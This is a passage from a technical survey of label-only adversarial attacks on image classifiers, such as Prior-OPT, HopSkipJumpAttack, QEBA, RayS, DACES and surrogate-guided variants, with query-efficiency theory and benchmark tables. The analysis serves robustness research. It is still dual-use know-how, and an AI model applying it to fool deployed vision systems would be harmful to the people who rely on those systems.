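The prior contributes its alignment $\alpha$ with the gradient. Each random direction contributes its average absolute cosine with the gradient, $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, reduced by the factor $\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}$ because the random directions can capture only the part of the gradient orthogonal to the prior. Dividing by $\sqrt q$ accounts for the length of the sum.

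Prior-Sign-OPT gives the prior the same weight as each random direction, however good the prior is. For a CIFAR-10 image with $d=3{,}072$ and $q=200$, Sign-OPT's estimate has an expected cosine of 0.204 with the gradient. Prior-Sign-OPT does better when $\alpha$ is between about 0.014 and 0.611, but raises the cosine to only 0.215 at best, when $\alpha$ is about 0.33. Above 0.611 it does worse than Sign-OPT. With a perfect prior, the other 199 directions are all perpendicular to the gradient, so their signs carry no information. The attack adds them anyway, and the cosine falls to $1/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.071.

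The 0.611 limit does not apply to larger images. At $d=150{,}528$ and $q=200$, Sign-OPT's cosine is 0.029, so the 0.071 that Prior-Sign-OPT gets from a perfect prior is still an improvement. But Prior-Sign-OPT wastes most of a good prior's information, because by the same formula its expected cosine never exceeds 0.076 at these settings.

### Prior-OPT: measuring the prior's slope

Prior-OPT uses signs only for the random directions. It adds the signed random directions together and scales the sum to length 1, which gives a single vector $\bar v_\perp$ perpendicular to all the priors. It then measures the slope of $g$ along each prior and along $\bar v_\perp$ by binary search:

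$$v^*=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\frac{g(\theta+\sigma p_i)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,p_i+\frac{g(\theta+\sigma\bar v_\perp)-g(\theta)}{\sigma}\,\bar v_\perp.$$

The attack weights each prior by its measured slope. A useless prior has a slope near zero, so it adds almost nothing to the estimate. If a prior points the wrong way, its slope has the opposite sign and the attack uses it in reverse. Attacks with hand-set weights don't make these corrections. The algorithm doesn't need the value of $\alpha$, because only the relative sizes of the slopes matter.

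The idea of measuring the weight came from score-based attacks. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, estimate $\alpha$ by dividing the slope along the prior by the length of the gradient, which they infer from the slopes along ten random directions. They then use $\alpha$ to calculate how strongly to bias their random samples towards the prior. With 50 samples per estimate on a 299 by 299 pixel picture, their formula gives the surrogate all the weight once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.019, and the attack then skips the sampling queries. A label-only attacker would need a binary search for each of these slopes. Prior-OPT needs only $s+1$ such slopes, in addition to the value of $g(\theta)$ that Sign-OPT also measures.

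Because the priors and $\bar v_\perp$ are perpendicular, their squared cosines with the gradient simply add up. Write $A=\alpha_1^2+\dots+\alpha_s^2$ for the share of the gradient's squared length that the priors capture. The theorem of Ma and colleagues then gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^2]=A+(1-A)\,\frac{1+2(q-s-1)/\pi}{d-s}.$$

The first term comes from the priors. The second is Sign-OPT's formula applied to the rest of the gradient, with $s$ fewer directions and $s$ fewer dimensions. The assumptions are the same as in the Sign-OPT theorem.

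For $q$ much smaller than $d$, Prior-OPT has a higher expected squared cosine than Sign-OPT when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_i^2>\frac{2s}{\pi d}.$$

The right-hand side is what the $s$ random directions would have contributed if the priors had not replaced them. For one prior and an ImageNet image, the condition is $|\alpha|>0.0021$. Ma and colleagues call this threshold relatively easy to satisfy. Even a random vector in place of the prior would meet it on average, because the mean squared cosine of a random direction is $1/d$, which is more than $2/(\pi d)$. The random vector would help only because Prior-OPT measures the slope along it exactly instead of finding only the sign, and the inequality does not count the queries needed for that measurement.

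### What a prior is worth in queries

Take one prior with $\alpha=0.1$, an ImageNet picture with $d=150{,}528$, and $q=200$. For Sign-OPT the expected squared cosine is 0.00085, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.03. For Prior-OPT it is

$$0.01+\frac{127.05}{150{,}527}\times0.99\approx0.0108,$$

or a cosine of about 0.10. The angle to the true gradient shrinks from 88.3 to 84.0 degrees. That looks like a small change, but the guaranteed progress of a step is proportional to the squared cosine, which is nearly 13 times as large. Random directions alone would need about 2,560 sign queries to match it.

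More generally, a prior is worth about $\pi d\alpha^2/2$ sign queries. This value grows with the square of the alignment, so halving $\alpha$ cuts it by three quarters. It also grows with the image dimension $d$, so at $\alpha=0.1$ a prior is worth about 2,360 sign queries on ImageNet but only 48 on CIFAR-10.

The theorem counts directions, and a fair comparison has to count queries. If one binary search takes $k$ queries, Prior-OPT's estimate takes $(q-s)+(s+1)k$, compared with $q$ for Sign-OPT, and both attacks also have to measure $g(\theta)$. With one prior and the earlier figures of 12 to 20 queries per search, Prior-OPT uses 23 to 39 more. Sign-OPT could spend those queries on additional random directions. At equal numbers of queries, the break-even condition becomes

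$$\sum_{i=1}^{s}\alpha_i^2>\frac{2(s+1)k}{\pi d}.$$

For one prior on ImageNet, the required alignment is then between 0.010 and 0.013, roughly five to six times the published threshold. The table gives the root-mean-square cosine for an ImageNet image with $q=200$, which is 0.029 for Sign-OPT. The last column compares a full step of Prior-OPT with a Sign-OPT step that uses enough directions to be equally accurate. It assumes 12 queries per search and five trial step lengths, as in the previous section, so the Prior-OPT step takes 295 queries.

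| Alignment $\alpha$ | Cosine, Prior-Sign-OPT | Cosine, Prior-OPT | Signs alone to match Prior-OPT | Queries Prior-OPT saves per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.031 | 220 | none |
| 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.035 | 290 | 19% |
| 0.04 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 580 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.104 | 2,560 | 89% |

Prior-Sign-OPT gains little in any of these rows, but it needs no extra queries to use the prior, which gives it an advantage when alignment is very low. Ma and colleagues suggest the same explanation for its better results in targeted attacks, where the surrogate often has to target a substitute class.

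### How well real networks align

An alignment of 0.1 is optimistic compared with the available measurements. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports average cosines between the gradients of five ImageNet networks. These were 0.03 to 0.04 between pairs of ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and each of the other four networks, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and each ResNet. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports similar values between surrogates and held-out target models, with averages of 0.024 for MI, an established transfer attack, and 0.032 for a variant designed to find weaknesses that the surrogates share. Among the surrogates, the average was 0.185 with MI, so priors from several surrogates may overlap noticeably.

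At 0.02 to 0.04, a prior is worth roughly 95 to 380 sign queries per step instead of 2,360, which is still a useful saving. At 0.01 it saves nothing, and a poorly chosen surrogate could easily be that far from the target.

These averages may understate the benefit, because positive and negative cosines cancel in them, whereas Prior-OPT gains from both. If the cosine were 0.06 for half the images and −0.02 for the other half, the average would be 0.02, but the mean squared cosine would be the same as if every image had a cosine of 0.045. On the other hand, the measurements use the gradient of a model's loss with respect to the picture, while the $\alpha$ in the theorem concerns the gradient of $g$, which depends on the target's boundary. The prior comes from the surrogate's boundary on the same ray. Early in an attack, both boundary points can lie far from the clean photo. In the maps of the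 anemone fish, the five networks gave different labels far from the original, and even the three ResNets disagreed.

Transfer attacks can succeed despite such low cosines because they often use large changes. In the 2016 experiments, untargeted adversarial images made on one network fooled another in 61 to 95 per cent of cases. They typically changed each colour value by about 23 on a scale of 0 to 255. For a VGG-19 input, that is an $\ell_2$ distortion of about 35, almost three times the success threshold that Ma and colleagues use. If the boundary is flat, a direction whose cosine with the target's gradient is 0.02 crosses it at about an eighth of the distance that a typical random direction needs, so it can transfer well even though it is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

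Alignment only partly determines transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that, on handwritten digits, higher alignment went with more similar adversarial changes on the two models. But it calls alignment a relative measure, because transfer also depends on the size of the target's gradients. Similarly, in ray search, the guaranteed progress of a step depends on the length of $\nabla g$ as well as the angle.

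Ma and colleagues describe their theory as applicable to all image classifiers because $\alpha$ captures the differences between models. The formula is that general, but it cannot predict $\alpha$ for a new pair of networks, and nearly all of the predicted benefit depends on $\alpha$.

### From one step to a whole search

How much a prior helps over a whole attack depends on how often the attack needs a new gradient estimate. On the flat boundary of the previous section, at distance 1 from the photo, one good estimate is enough and takes about 1,570 signs. A prior with $\alpha=0.03$ replaces about 213 of them, or 14 per cent, before counting the queries needed to measure its slope. With $\alpha=0.1$, the attacker could follow the prior straight to an adversarial picture at distance 10, which is below the threshold of 12.3. On a curved boundary, the attack needs a new estimate at every stage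 and the surrogate supplies a new prior each time, so the saving recurs as long as the alignment does not fall during the search.

A surrogate's gradient probably becomes less useful as an attack proceeds. Cheng, Dong and colleagues tracked the cosine between a ResNet-152 surrogate's gradient and the true gradient during score-based attacks on Inception-v3, and found that the surrogate was useful at the start but became less so as the attack went on. In ray search, there is another reason to expect a decline. At the direction where the target's boundary distance $g$ is smallest, the gradient of $g$ is zero, but the gradient of the surrogate's boundary distance usually is not. Near that direction, following the surrogate leads towards the surrogate's nearest boundary and away from the target's.

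Random directions keep the search going when this happens. If $\alpha$ falls to zero, Prior-OPT is still almost as accurate as Sign-OPT, whereas an estimate made only from priors contains no useful information. Ma and colleagues tested versions without random directions in targeted attacks on GC ViT, a vision transformer. With a single ResNet-50 prior, the mean distortion stayed near 53 between 1,000 and 20,000 queries, while Sign-OPT, which uses no surrogate, reached about 13. One likely cause is that a failed step leaves $\theta$ unchanged, so the surrogate returns the same prior and the attack repeats the same step.

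Early in a search, however, 200 directions may be too many. In the example with $\alpha=0.1$, the random directions account for most of the queries but only about 8 per cent of the squared cosine. When Ma and colleagues varied $q$ in untargeted attacks on Swin Transformer, smaller values gave better results at first and worse results later, as one would expect if the prior is most accurate at the beginning.

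No theorem yet covers a whole search on a realistic boundary. Xu and colleagues build the same prior and projection into an accelerated search and prove a convergence rate for an idealised version, but they assume that the boundary distance is smooth and convex. Their practical algorithm also needs extra queries at every step to estimate how much of the gradient the priors capture.

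## Experiments with attacks that use labels alone

The first label-only attack to work on ImageNet networks needed about 1.2 million queries to converge on one photo. Later attacks produce an adversarial image close to the original within a few thousand queries, partly by getting more information from each label and partly by making assumptions about images or the shape of the decision boundary. Getting more from each label should help against any target, but the assumptions help only where they hold.

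### The Boundary Attack and its discarded labels

The Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the network mislabels and moves it towards the cat photo. At each step it draws a small random change and adjusts it so that the picture stays the same distance from the photo. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the picture slightly towards the photo and queries again, keeping the new picture only if it is also mislabelled. Near a flat boundary, about half of these sideways moves should leave the picture mislabelled, so the attack shortens them when far fewer than half do and lengthens them otherwise. It stops when even tiny moves towards the photo fail.

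Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on 250 ImageNet photos. On ResNet-50, its median score corresponds to an $\ell_2$ distortion of about 0.12. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, two standard attacks that use the network's gradients, reached about 0.11 and 0.18. An attacker who sees only labels can find changes about as small as one with full access, but needs far more predictions. Over 20 photos, the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million predictions, while DeepFool averaged 7 predictions and 37 gradients. Brendel and colleagues point out that an attacker who only wants an imperceptible change can stop much earlier.

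The walk makes its queries near the boundary, where labels are informative, but uses each label only to accept or reject a move. A rejected move shows which side of the boundary that direction leads to, but the attack immediately discards this information.

### HopSkipJumpAttack: averaging labels into a gradient

Chen and colleagues identified these rejections as a source of waste and designed HopSkipJumpAttack to learn from them. From a point on the boundary, the attack queries $B$ nearby pictures, each displaced by a tiny distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u_b$. It records $\phi_b=+1$ if the picture is adversarial and $-1$ if it is not, and estimates the direction that leads into the adversarial region as

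$$\frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\phi_b-\bar\phi\right)u_b,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average answer. Subtracting the average corrects for a starting point slightly off the boundary. If 70 of 100 pictures are adversarial, the average is 0.4, so each adversarial picture gets a weight of 0.6 and each of the others a weight of −1.4. The rarer answer counts for more, and the estimate becomes less noisy.

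The attack then moves along the estimated direction, halving the step size until the picture is adversarial, and returns to the boundary by binary search on the line towards the photo. Step $t$ uses $100\sqrt t$ test pictures to estimate the direction, so later estimates are more accurate. At the precision Chen and colleagues prescribe for ImageNet, each binary search takes about 26 queries. In total, 5,000 queries allow roughly 16 steps.

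Chen and colleagues compared three attacks on 100 ImageNet photos, with ResNet-50 as the target. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distortion.

| Goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| Untargeted | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | 2.30 |
| Untargeted | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| Targeted | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
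| Targeted | 5,000 | 82.91 | 71.83 | 38.79 |
| Targeted | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

For both untargeted and targeted attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack achieved less distortion with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Both methods receive only labels, and neither assumes anything about photographs, so HopSkipJumpAttack needs fewer queries because it makes better use of each label. Targeted attacks still needed many queries. Their median distortion fell below 12.3, the success threshold that Ma and colleagues use, only with 20,000 queries.

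### OPT and Sign-OPT: from binary searches to single queries

OPT replaces the Boundary Attack's walk with a search over directions, but on large images this change alone saved few queries. On ResNet-50, Cheng, Le and colleagues measured a mean distortion of 4.71 after 127,086 queries, compared with 5.98 for the Boundary Attack after 123,407. Each slope estimate still required a binary search. The new formulation also extended label-only attacks to other kinds of model, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, which gradient-based attacks cannot handle even with full access to the model. OPT found imperceptible changes that fooled these trees within 30,000 queries.

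Sign-OPT, which needs only one query per direction, saved far more queries. Cheng, Singh and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet photos. On ResNet-50, its mean distortion was 2.99 after 30,000 queries, while OPT's was still 4.27 after 160,000. Across their datasets, they reported that Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries. This roughly matches the theory, in which gradient estimates take about 8 to 13 times fewer queries. This saving, too, requires no assumption about images.

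Cheng, Singh and colleagues found that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack used about the same number of queries on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. HopSkipJumpAttack was slightly ahead at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with less distortion. This is unsurprising, because both attacks collect one sign per random direction at a point on the boundary. ARS-OPT, a later refinement of ray search, changes how the search moves between gradient estimates. Xu and colleagues report that it beat 13 earlier attacks.

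Distortions reported in different papers can differ widely even for the same attack and network. For the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, Chen and colleagues report a median of 2.71 after 20,000 queries, while Cheng, Singh and colleagues report a mean of 17.40 after 30,000. A few difficult photos can inflate a mean. The starting points probably differed as well. Chen and colleagues gradually mixed noise into each photo until the label changed. In the other experiment, the mean distortion was still 209.63 after 4,000 queries, so the attack probably started much farther from the original photos. Ratios between attacks in the same experiment are therefore more informative than distortions from different experiments.

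### QEBA: searching fewer dimensions

Dimension reduction saves queries by limiting the search to changes that are likely to matter. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, kept the steps of HopSkipJumpAttack and changed only how it draws its random directions. They built three versions:

- QEBA-S draws random colour values on a grid of 56 by 56 and enlarges it smoothly to 224 by 224.
- QEBA-F draws random patterns from the lowest frequencies of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses.
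- QEBA-I uses directions in which the gradients of other networks vary most.

Each version searches 9,408 dimensions, one sixteenth of the full number.

Only QEBA-S and QEBA-F work without surrogate models. For QEBA-I, Li, Xu and colleagues computed gradients on 280,000 ImageNet photos with five pretrained networks, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and extracted the main directions by principal component analysis. The attacker therefore needs models for similar images, but uses them only beforehand and doesn't compute a surrogate gradient for the photo under attack.

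By the argument in the theory section, the restriction helps if the smaller space contains more than one sixteenth of the gradient's squared length. Li, Xu and colleagues report that it can contain half of the gradient's length, which is a quarter of its squared length. Each label should then contribute four times as much to the squared cosine, which doubles the cosine. They state that the cosine rises from 0.02 to 0.06 with 100 queries, but their formula gives only about 0.04, which agrees with the doubling.

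They tested targeted attacks on ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet photos. One of their success thresholds, a mean squared change of 0.001 per colour value, is equivalent to the $\ell_2$ limit of 12.3 that Ma and colleagues use.

| Queries | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

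By interpolation between these rows, QEBA-S needed a little under 60 per cent of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries for the same success rate. This saving is useful but far from fourfold, perhaps because the attack still needs many steps when the boundary is curved. Using the gradients of five other networks had no clear advantage over using smoothness alone. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that 280,000 photos were too few to find the best directions in such a large space.

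A restricted search could stall when the remaining improvement lies in fine detail. Cheng, Singh and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran the Biased Boundary Attack, which favours low-frequency noise, without its surrogate. Its mean distortion on ResNet-50 was 16.69 after 4,000 queries, lower than Sign-OPT's 23.19. After 160,000 queries it was still 12.88, while Sign-OPT's had fallen to 1.21. The QEBA experiment shows no such plateau up to 20,000 queries. When the limit on the mean squared change was ten times as strict, QEBA-S succeeded on 70 per cent of pairs and HopSkipJumpAttack on 28 per cent.

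### RayS and ADBA: flipping blocks of signs

Attacks that limit the $\ell_\infty$ distortion can simplify the search further. Once one colour value changes by 0.05, changing all the others by 0.05 does not increase this distortion, so the attacker only has to decide whether to raise or lower each value. *RayS* (Chen, 2020) therefore searches only directions in which each entry is +1 or −1, and estimates no gradients.

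RayS starts by raising every value equally. It splits the list of values into two blocks and flips the sign of the change in one block at a time, keeping a flip if it brings the boundary closer. One query at the current best distance shows whether a flip helps, and if it does, a binary search finds the new distance. RayS then repeats this with 4 blocks, 8 blocks and so on. Even at one query per block, a budget of 1,000 queries covers only about nine rounds, after which a block still holds about 300 colour values. So in practice RayS is also a form of dimension reduction, and it assumes that neighbouring values should change in the same direction.

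This assumption holds only loosely. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* examined the largest 2 per cent of gradient entries in several ImageNet networks. Among these entries, runs of the same sign averaged about one value in length in convolutional networks and two in vision transformers. RayS still works, presumably because a coarse pattern can fool a network without getting every sign right.

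ADBA keeps the blocks but avoids the binary searches. It flips two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate directions, and queries both at the current distance. If neither picture is adversarial, it keeps the old direction. If only one is, it adopts its direction. If both are, it reduces the distance in steps until one of them fails or it reaches a limit, such as eight steps.

Suppose the current distance is 0.30 and the boundary lies at 0.24 along candidate A and at 0.27 along candidate B. At 0.30 both pictures are adversarial. At 0.26 only A is, so ADBA adopts A and continues from 0.26. This identifies the better direction without locating either boundary exactly. A binary search would have used more queries to get from 0.26 to 0.24, and the next flip may make that extra precision irrelevant.

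The same 2026 paper introduced DPAttack, which also changes the starting direction. Without querying the model, DPAttack measures how strongly each frequency varies in the clean photo, draws random noise with the same profile, and uses the signs of that noise as the starting direction. The search then flips runs of equal sign in this pattern instead of blocks of fixed size. The table compares the three attacks on ResNet-50 with 200 photos and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05.

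| | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within 50 queries | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| Success within 200 queries | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Success within 1,000 queries | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| Success within 5,000 queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Median queries, budget 5,000 | 263 | 102 | 39 |

The last row is a fair comparison because all three attacks succeeded on every photo. ADBA and RayS rely on the same assumption about images, so ADBA's advantage comes from using fewer queries per comparison. DPAttack's lead at small budgets comes largely from its first direction, which reaches the boundary at an average distance of 0.078, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's.

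The paper attributes this good start to networks being most sensitive at the frequencies where clean photos vary most. For brightness, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was 0.81 in a vision transformer but only 0.03 in ResNet-50, where the start still worked well. Two simpler patterns, made of equal-sign blocks and coloured squares, also began at average distances of only 0.108 and 0.091. Coherent patches of change may therefore matter more than an exact match to the photo's frequencies.

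These query counts are not comparable with those for $\ell_2$ attacks, because changing every value by 0.05 gives an $\ell_2$ distortion of 19.4, well above the limit of 12.3. The paper's results for HopSkipJumpAttack look unreliable. The reported success rate is 21 per cent after 5,000 queries, but in Chen and colleagues' experiments the median $\ell_\infty$ distortion on a ResNet-50 at that budget was 0.017, so more than half of the attacks were far below the limit of 0.05. Different photos or network weights could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

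### SurFree, Triangle Attack and CGBA: using the boundary's shape

Geometric attacks save queries by assuming that the boundary is nearly flat over short distances. Let $r$ be the distance from the photo to the current adversarial picture, which lies on the boundary. In any plane through these two points, the shortest line from the photo to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle. All points where such a right angle is possible lie on the circle whose diameter joins the photo to the adversarial picture. The attacker therefore needs to search only along this circle. A point on it at angle $\varphi$ from the current direction lies at distance

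$$r\cos\varphi$$

from the photo. A binary search over $\varphi$ finds the best point in the plane.

An attack must also choose which plane to search. SurFree picks planes at random, so it uses no queries to estimate gradients, and it makes a small gain in each of many planes. CGBA, though a geometric attack, first estimates the gradient direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary, by querying random pictures around a boundary point. It then searches a semicircle in the plane containing that direction. GeoDA, an earlier attack, also estimates this direction and relies on the boundary being almost flat near the photo.

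Triangle Attack estimates no gradient and does not insist on a right angle. It forms a triangle from the photo, the current adversarial picture and a candidate. If the angle at the candidate is $c$, the law of sines gives the candidate's distance from the photo as

$$r\,\frac{\sin(\varphi+c)}{\sin c}.$$

At $c=90^\circ$ this is the circle formula. With $r=10$ and $\varphi=20^\circ$, it gives 9.4. Widening $c$ to $100^\circ$ gives 8.8, a larger reduction, but the result is less likely to remain adversarial. The attack adjusts the angles according to the labels it receives.

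These attacks check every candidate against the target's label, so a wrong assumption about the boundary's shape wastes queries but cannot produce a false success. Part of the query saving in SurFree and Triangle Attack comes from the properties of images rather than from geometry, because both attacks build their planes from low-frequency changes.

### DACES: skipping queries whose answers are predictable

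*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) returns to random sampling without gradients or geometry. Its attack, DACES, adapts the evolution strategy CMA-ES. In each generation, DACES draws about 23 changes from a bell-shaped distribution and ranks them by distortion, with a large penalty for any that fail to fool the network. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best half. An earlier label-only attack used the (1+1) version of CMA-ES, which creates one new picture at a time and keeps the better of the old and new ones.

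DACES starts at the clean photo and quickly widens its sampling distribution until a sample fools the network. It therefore avoids starting from a distant picture and moving a long way back toward the clean photo, as most label-only attacks have to do.

Its main saving comes from deciding which samples to query. The attacker can compute every sample's distortion without the target, so the labels only serve to identify samples that fail. DACES increases the number of queries in three stages:

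1. It queries only the sample closest to the photo. If that one fools the network, DACES assumes that the more distant ones do too.
2. After the closest sample fails for the first time, it queries the few samples that most influence the next distribution, usually six.
3. When at least three quarters of those fail, it queries the whole generation.

DACES can return from the third stage to the second, but never to the first. Duwe and colleagues report that the scheme allows 80 per cent more generations on the same query budget, or about 13 queries per generation instead of 23. It uses labels more efficiently because the skipped queries would have given the attacker little information. The rule assumes that samples farther from the photo are more likely to be adversarial, which may not be true of every boundary.

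On ImageNet, DACES also depends on dimension reduction. It creates its changes at low resolution, for example on a 16 by 16 grid, and enlarges them to full size. The better of its two versions copies each coarse pixel into a block. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, it searches at full resolution.

Duwe and colleagues ran untargeted $\ell_2$ attacks with 30,000 queries on 200 photos per network. They tested seven ImageNet networks, three of them hardened by training on adversarial examples, and four CIFAR-100 networks. They scored each attack by the area under its curve of distortion against queries. The table shows this area divided by 30,000, which is the average distortion over the run. Lower is better, and the score reflects how quickly an attack reduces distortion as well as how low the distortion is at the end.

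| | DACES | HopSkipJumpAttack | CGBA | Triangle Attack | (1+1) strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12.6 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 7.1 | 7.3 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Mean of 7 ImageNet networks | 4.9 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Mean of 4 CIFAR-100 networks | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Seconds per image, ImageNet | 25 | – | 75 | 126 | 301 |
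| Seconds per image, CIFAR-100 | 24 | – | 24 | 108 | 169 |

DACES had the lowest average distortion on ImageNet, but CGBA and HopSkipJumpAttack both did better on CIFAR-100. On the CIFAR-100 version of ResNet-50, for example, HopSkipJumpAttack's average distortion was 0.18, against 0.71 for DACES. The abstract claims that DACES had the best average performance across both datasets, but this is true only if all eleven networks are averaged together, and the larger ImageNet distortions dominate that average.

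This reversal suggests that much of DACES's lead over HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet comes from dimension reduction rather than from evolution. DACES searched a small space there, while HopSkipJumpAttack searched all 150,528 dimensions. The experiment did not include QEBA, which adds dimension reduction to HopSkipJumpAttack and would have helped separate the two effects. Duwe and colleagues also tuned DACES with automated configuration software but ran the other attacks with their published settings.

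CGBA relies on the boundary's shape, so its results varied between models, as expected. It was the best attack on the vision transformer at every query budget and the worst on ResNet-50. Some of its poor results may be due to the implementation, because the ordinary variant failed in most cases and Duwe and colleagues could use only the one for strongly curved boundaries. On the two standard ResNets, Triangle Attack performed best up to about 3,000 queries, and DACES performed best after that.

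Running time depends mainly on how many pictures an attack can process at once. DACES evaluates its samples together on a GPU, whereas the (1+1) strategy needs each answer before it can create the next picture. The table omits times for HopSkipJumpAttack because the available code runs only on CPUs. On CPUs, DACES took 4,332 seconds per photo against ResNet-50 and HopSkipJumpAttack took 4,743. HopSkipJumpAttack also sends most of its queries in batches, so a GPU version might close much of the gap with the DACES times in the table.

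No single attack was best on every photo. When Duwe and colleagues took the smallest change that any of the five attacks found for each ImageNet photo, the average distortion was 1.44, compared with 2.26 without DACES. Someone measuring a network's robustness with only one of these attacks would therefore overestimate how large a change the network can withstand.

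## Experiments with surrogates weighted by hand

A surrogate can help a label-only search by producing the starting picture, influencing which random changes the attack tries, or supplying a direction for the gradient estimate. In the attacks described here, the designer decides in advance how closely the search follows the surrogate. This avoids the queries that Prior-OPT uses to measure a prior's slope. But the attack then follows the surrogate just as closely on photos where its gradient is wrong, which is why Ma and colleagues criticise constant weights.

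### Biased Boundary Attack: mixing the surrogate into the noise

The original Boundary Attack tries sideways moves in all directions with equal probability. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, made promising directions more likely. At each step, their attack moves the current picture slightly towards the original photo and computes the surrogate's gradient there. It removes the part of the gradient that lies along the line to the photo, which leaves a sideways direction $p$ of length 1. It then draws a random sideways direction $u$, also of length 1, and tries

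$$(1-w)\,u + w\,p.$$

The prior weight $w$ is a constant. At $w=0$ the attack does not use the surrogate, and at $w=1$ the sideways move is the same as a step of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard gradient-based attack. Brunner and colleagues found that values up to 0.5 generally worked well.

The attack also uses two biases that need no surrogate. One replaces independent noise with smooth Perlin noise, a pattern from computer graphics. The other is a mask that concentrates the changes on pixels where the current picture differs most from the original. If the cat and the dalmatian both sit on grass, the mask leaves the grass mostly unchanged.

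The test ran targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 ImageNet photos, using Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate. An attack succeeded if its $\ell_2$ distortion fell below 25.89, a fairly loose limit equal to the distortion from changing every colour value by 0.05. Every version started from the same pictures, so the surrogate could help only in the later steps.

| Other biases | 5,000 queries, no surrogate | 5,000 queries, surrogate | 15,000 queries, no surrogate | 15,000 queries, surrogate |
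|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 19% | 33% | 38% |
| Mask | 22% | 26% | 44% | 49% |
| Perlin noise | 31% | 32% | 57% | 60% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 46% | 48% | 80% | 85% |

The surrogate added at most 5 percentage points to the success rate, while Perlin noise alone added 24 at 15,000 queries. With both other biases on, adding the surrogate reduced the median number of queries until success only from 5,485 to 5,432. At 10,000 queries, the success rate was slightly lower with the surrogate (69 per cent) than without it (72 per cent).

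Brunner and colleagues blame a weak surrogate. A PGD transfer attack using the same network succeeded on only 9 per cent of the photos. In a 2018 competition with 64-by-64-pixel images and 1,000 queries per image, they used a stronger pair of surrogates, one of them trained on adversarial examples. Perlin noise lowered the median distortion from 20.2 to 15.1, and adding the surrogates lowered it to 9.5.

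A prior with the same alignment helps less on small images, so the larger gain in the competition probably came from better alignment. The small budget may also have helped, because surrogate gradients tend to be most useful early in a search.

### Output-diversified sampling: random directions from a surrogate

A surrogate can also supply the randomness itself. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, start from the observation that random pixel noise hardly changes a network's scores. Their method, output-diversified sampling, chooses a random change in the scores first and then finds a change to the picture that produces it on the surrogate. It draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the 1,000 classes, computes the gradient of the weighted sum of the surrogate's scores, and scales this gradient to length 1:

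$$v=\frac{\nabla_x\left(w_d^{\top}f(x)\right)}{\left\|\nabla_x\left(w_d^{\top}f(x)\right)\right\|_2}.$$

Here $f$ contains the surrogate's scores and $w_d$ the random class weights. The attack needs no scores from the target.

Tashiro and colleagues checked that this variety carries over to another network by computing directions on VGG-19 and applying them to ResNet-50. The average distance between the resulting sets of scores was 0.79, compared with 0.07 for random noise of the same length. Networks with random weights did not work as surrogates, so a surrogate needs to have learned something about images.

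They then replaced the Boundary Attack's noise with these directions, picking one of four surrogates (VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-V2) at random for each step. The table gives median $\ell_2$ distortions on ResNet-50 for 300 ImageNet photos. All rows except HopSkipJumpAttack use the Boundary Attack and differ only in where the directions come from.

| Source of directions | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 10,000 |
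|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 45.07 | 4.30 | 73.94 | 27.05 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack, no surrogate | 14.86 | 1.79 | 65.88 | 18.25 |
| Diversified, four surrogates | 7.57 | 0.57 | 27.24 | 3.76 |
| Diversified, DenseNet-121 only | 10.12 | 0.76 | 32.63 | 7.44 |
| Diversified, VGG-19 only | 22.68 | 1.52 | 49.18 | 17.75 |
| Diversified, five surrogates trained on other classes | 11.27 | 0.98 | 41.67 | 8.39 |
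| Away from the original class, four surrogates | 7.65 | 2.01 | 28.16 | 16.59 |

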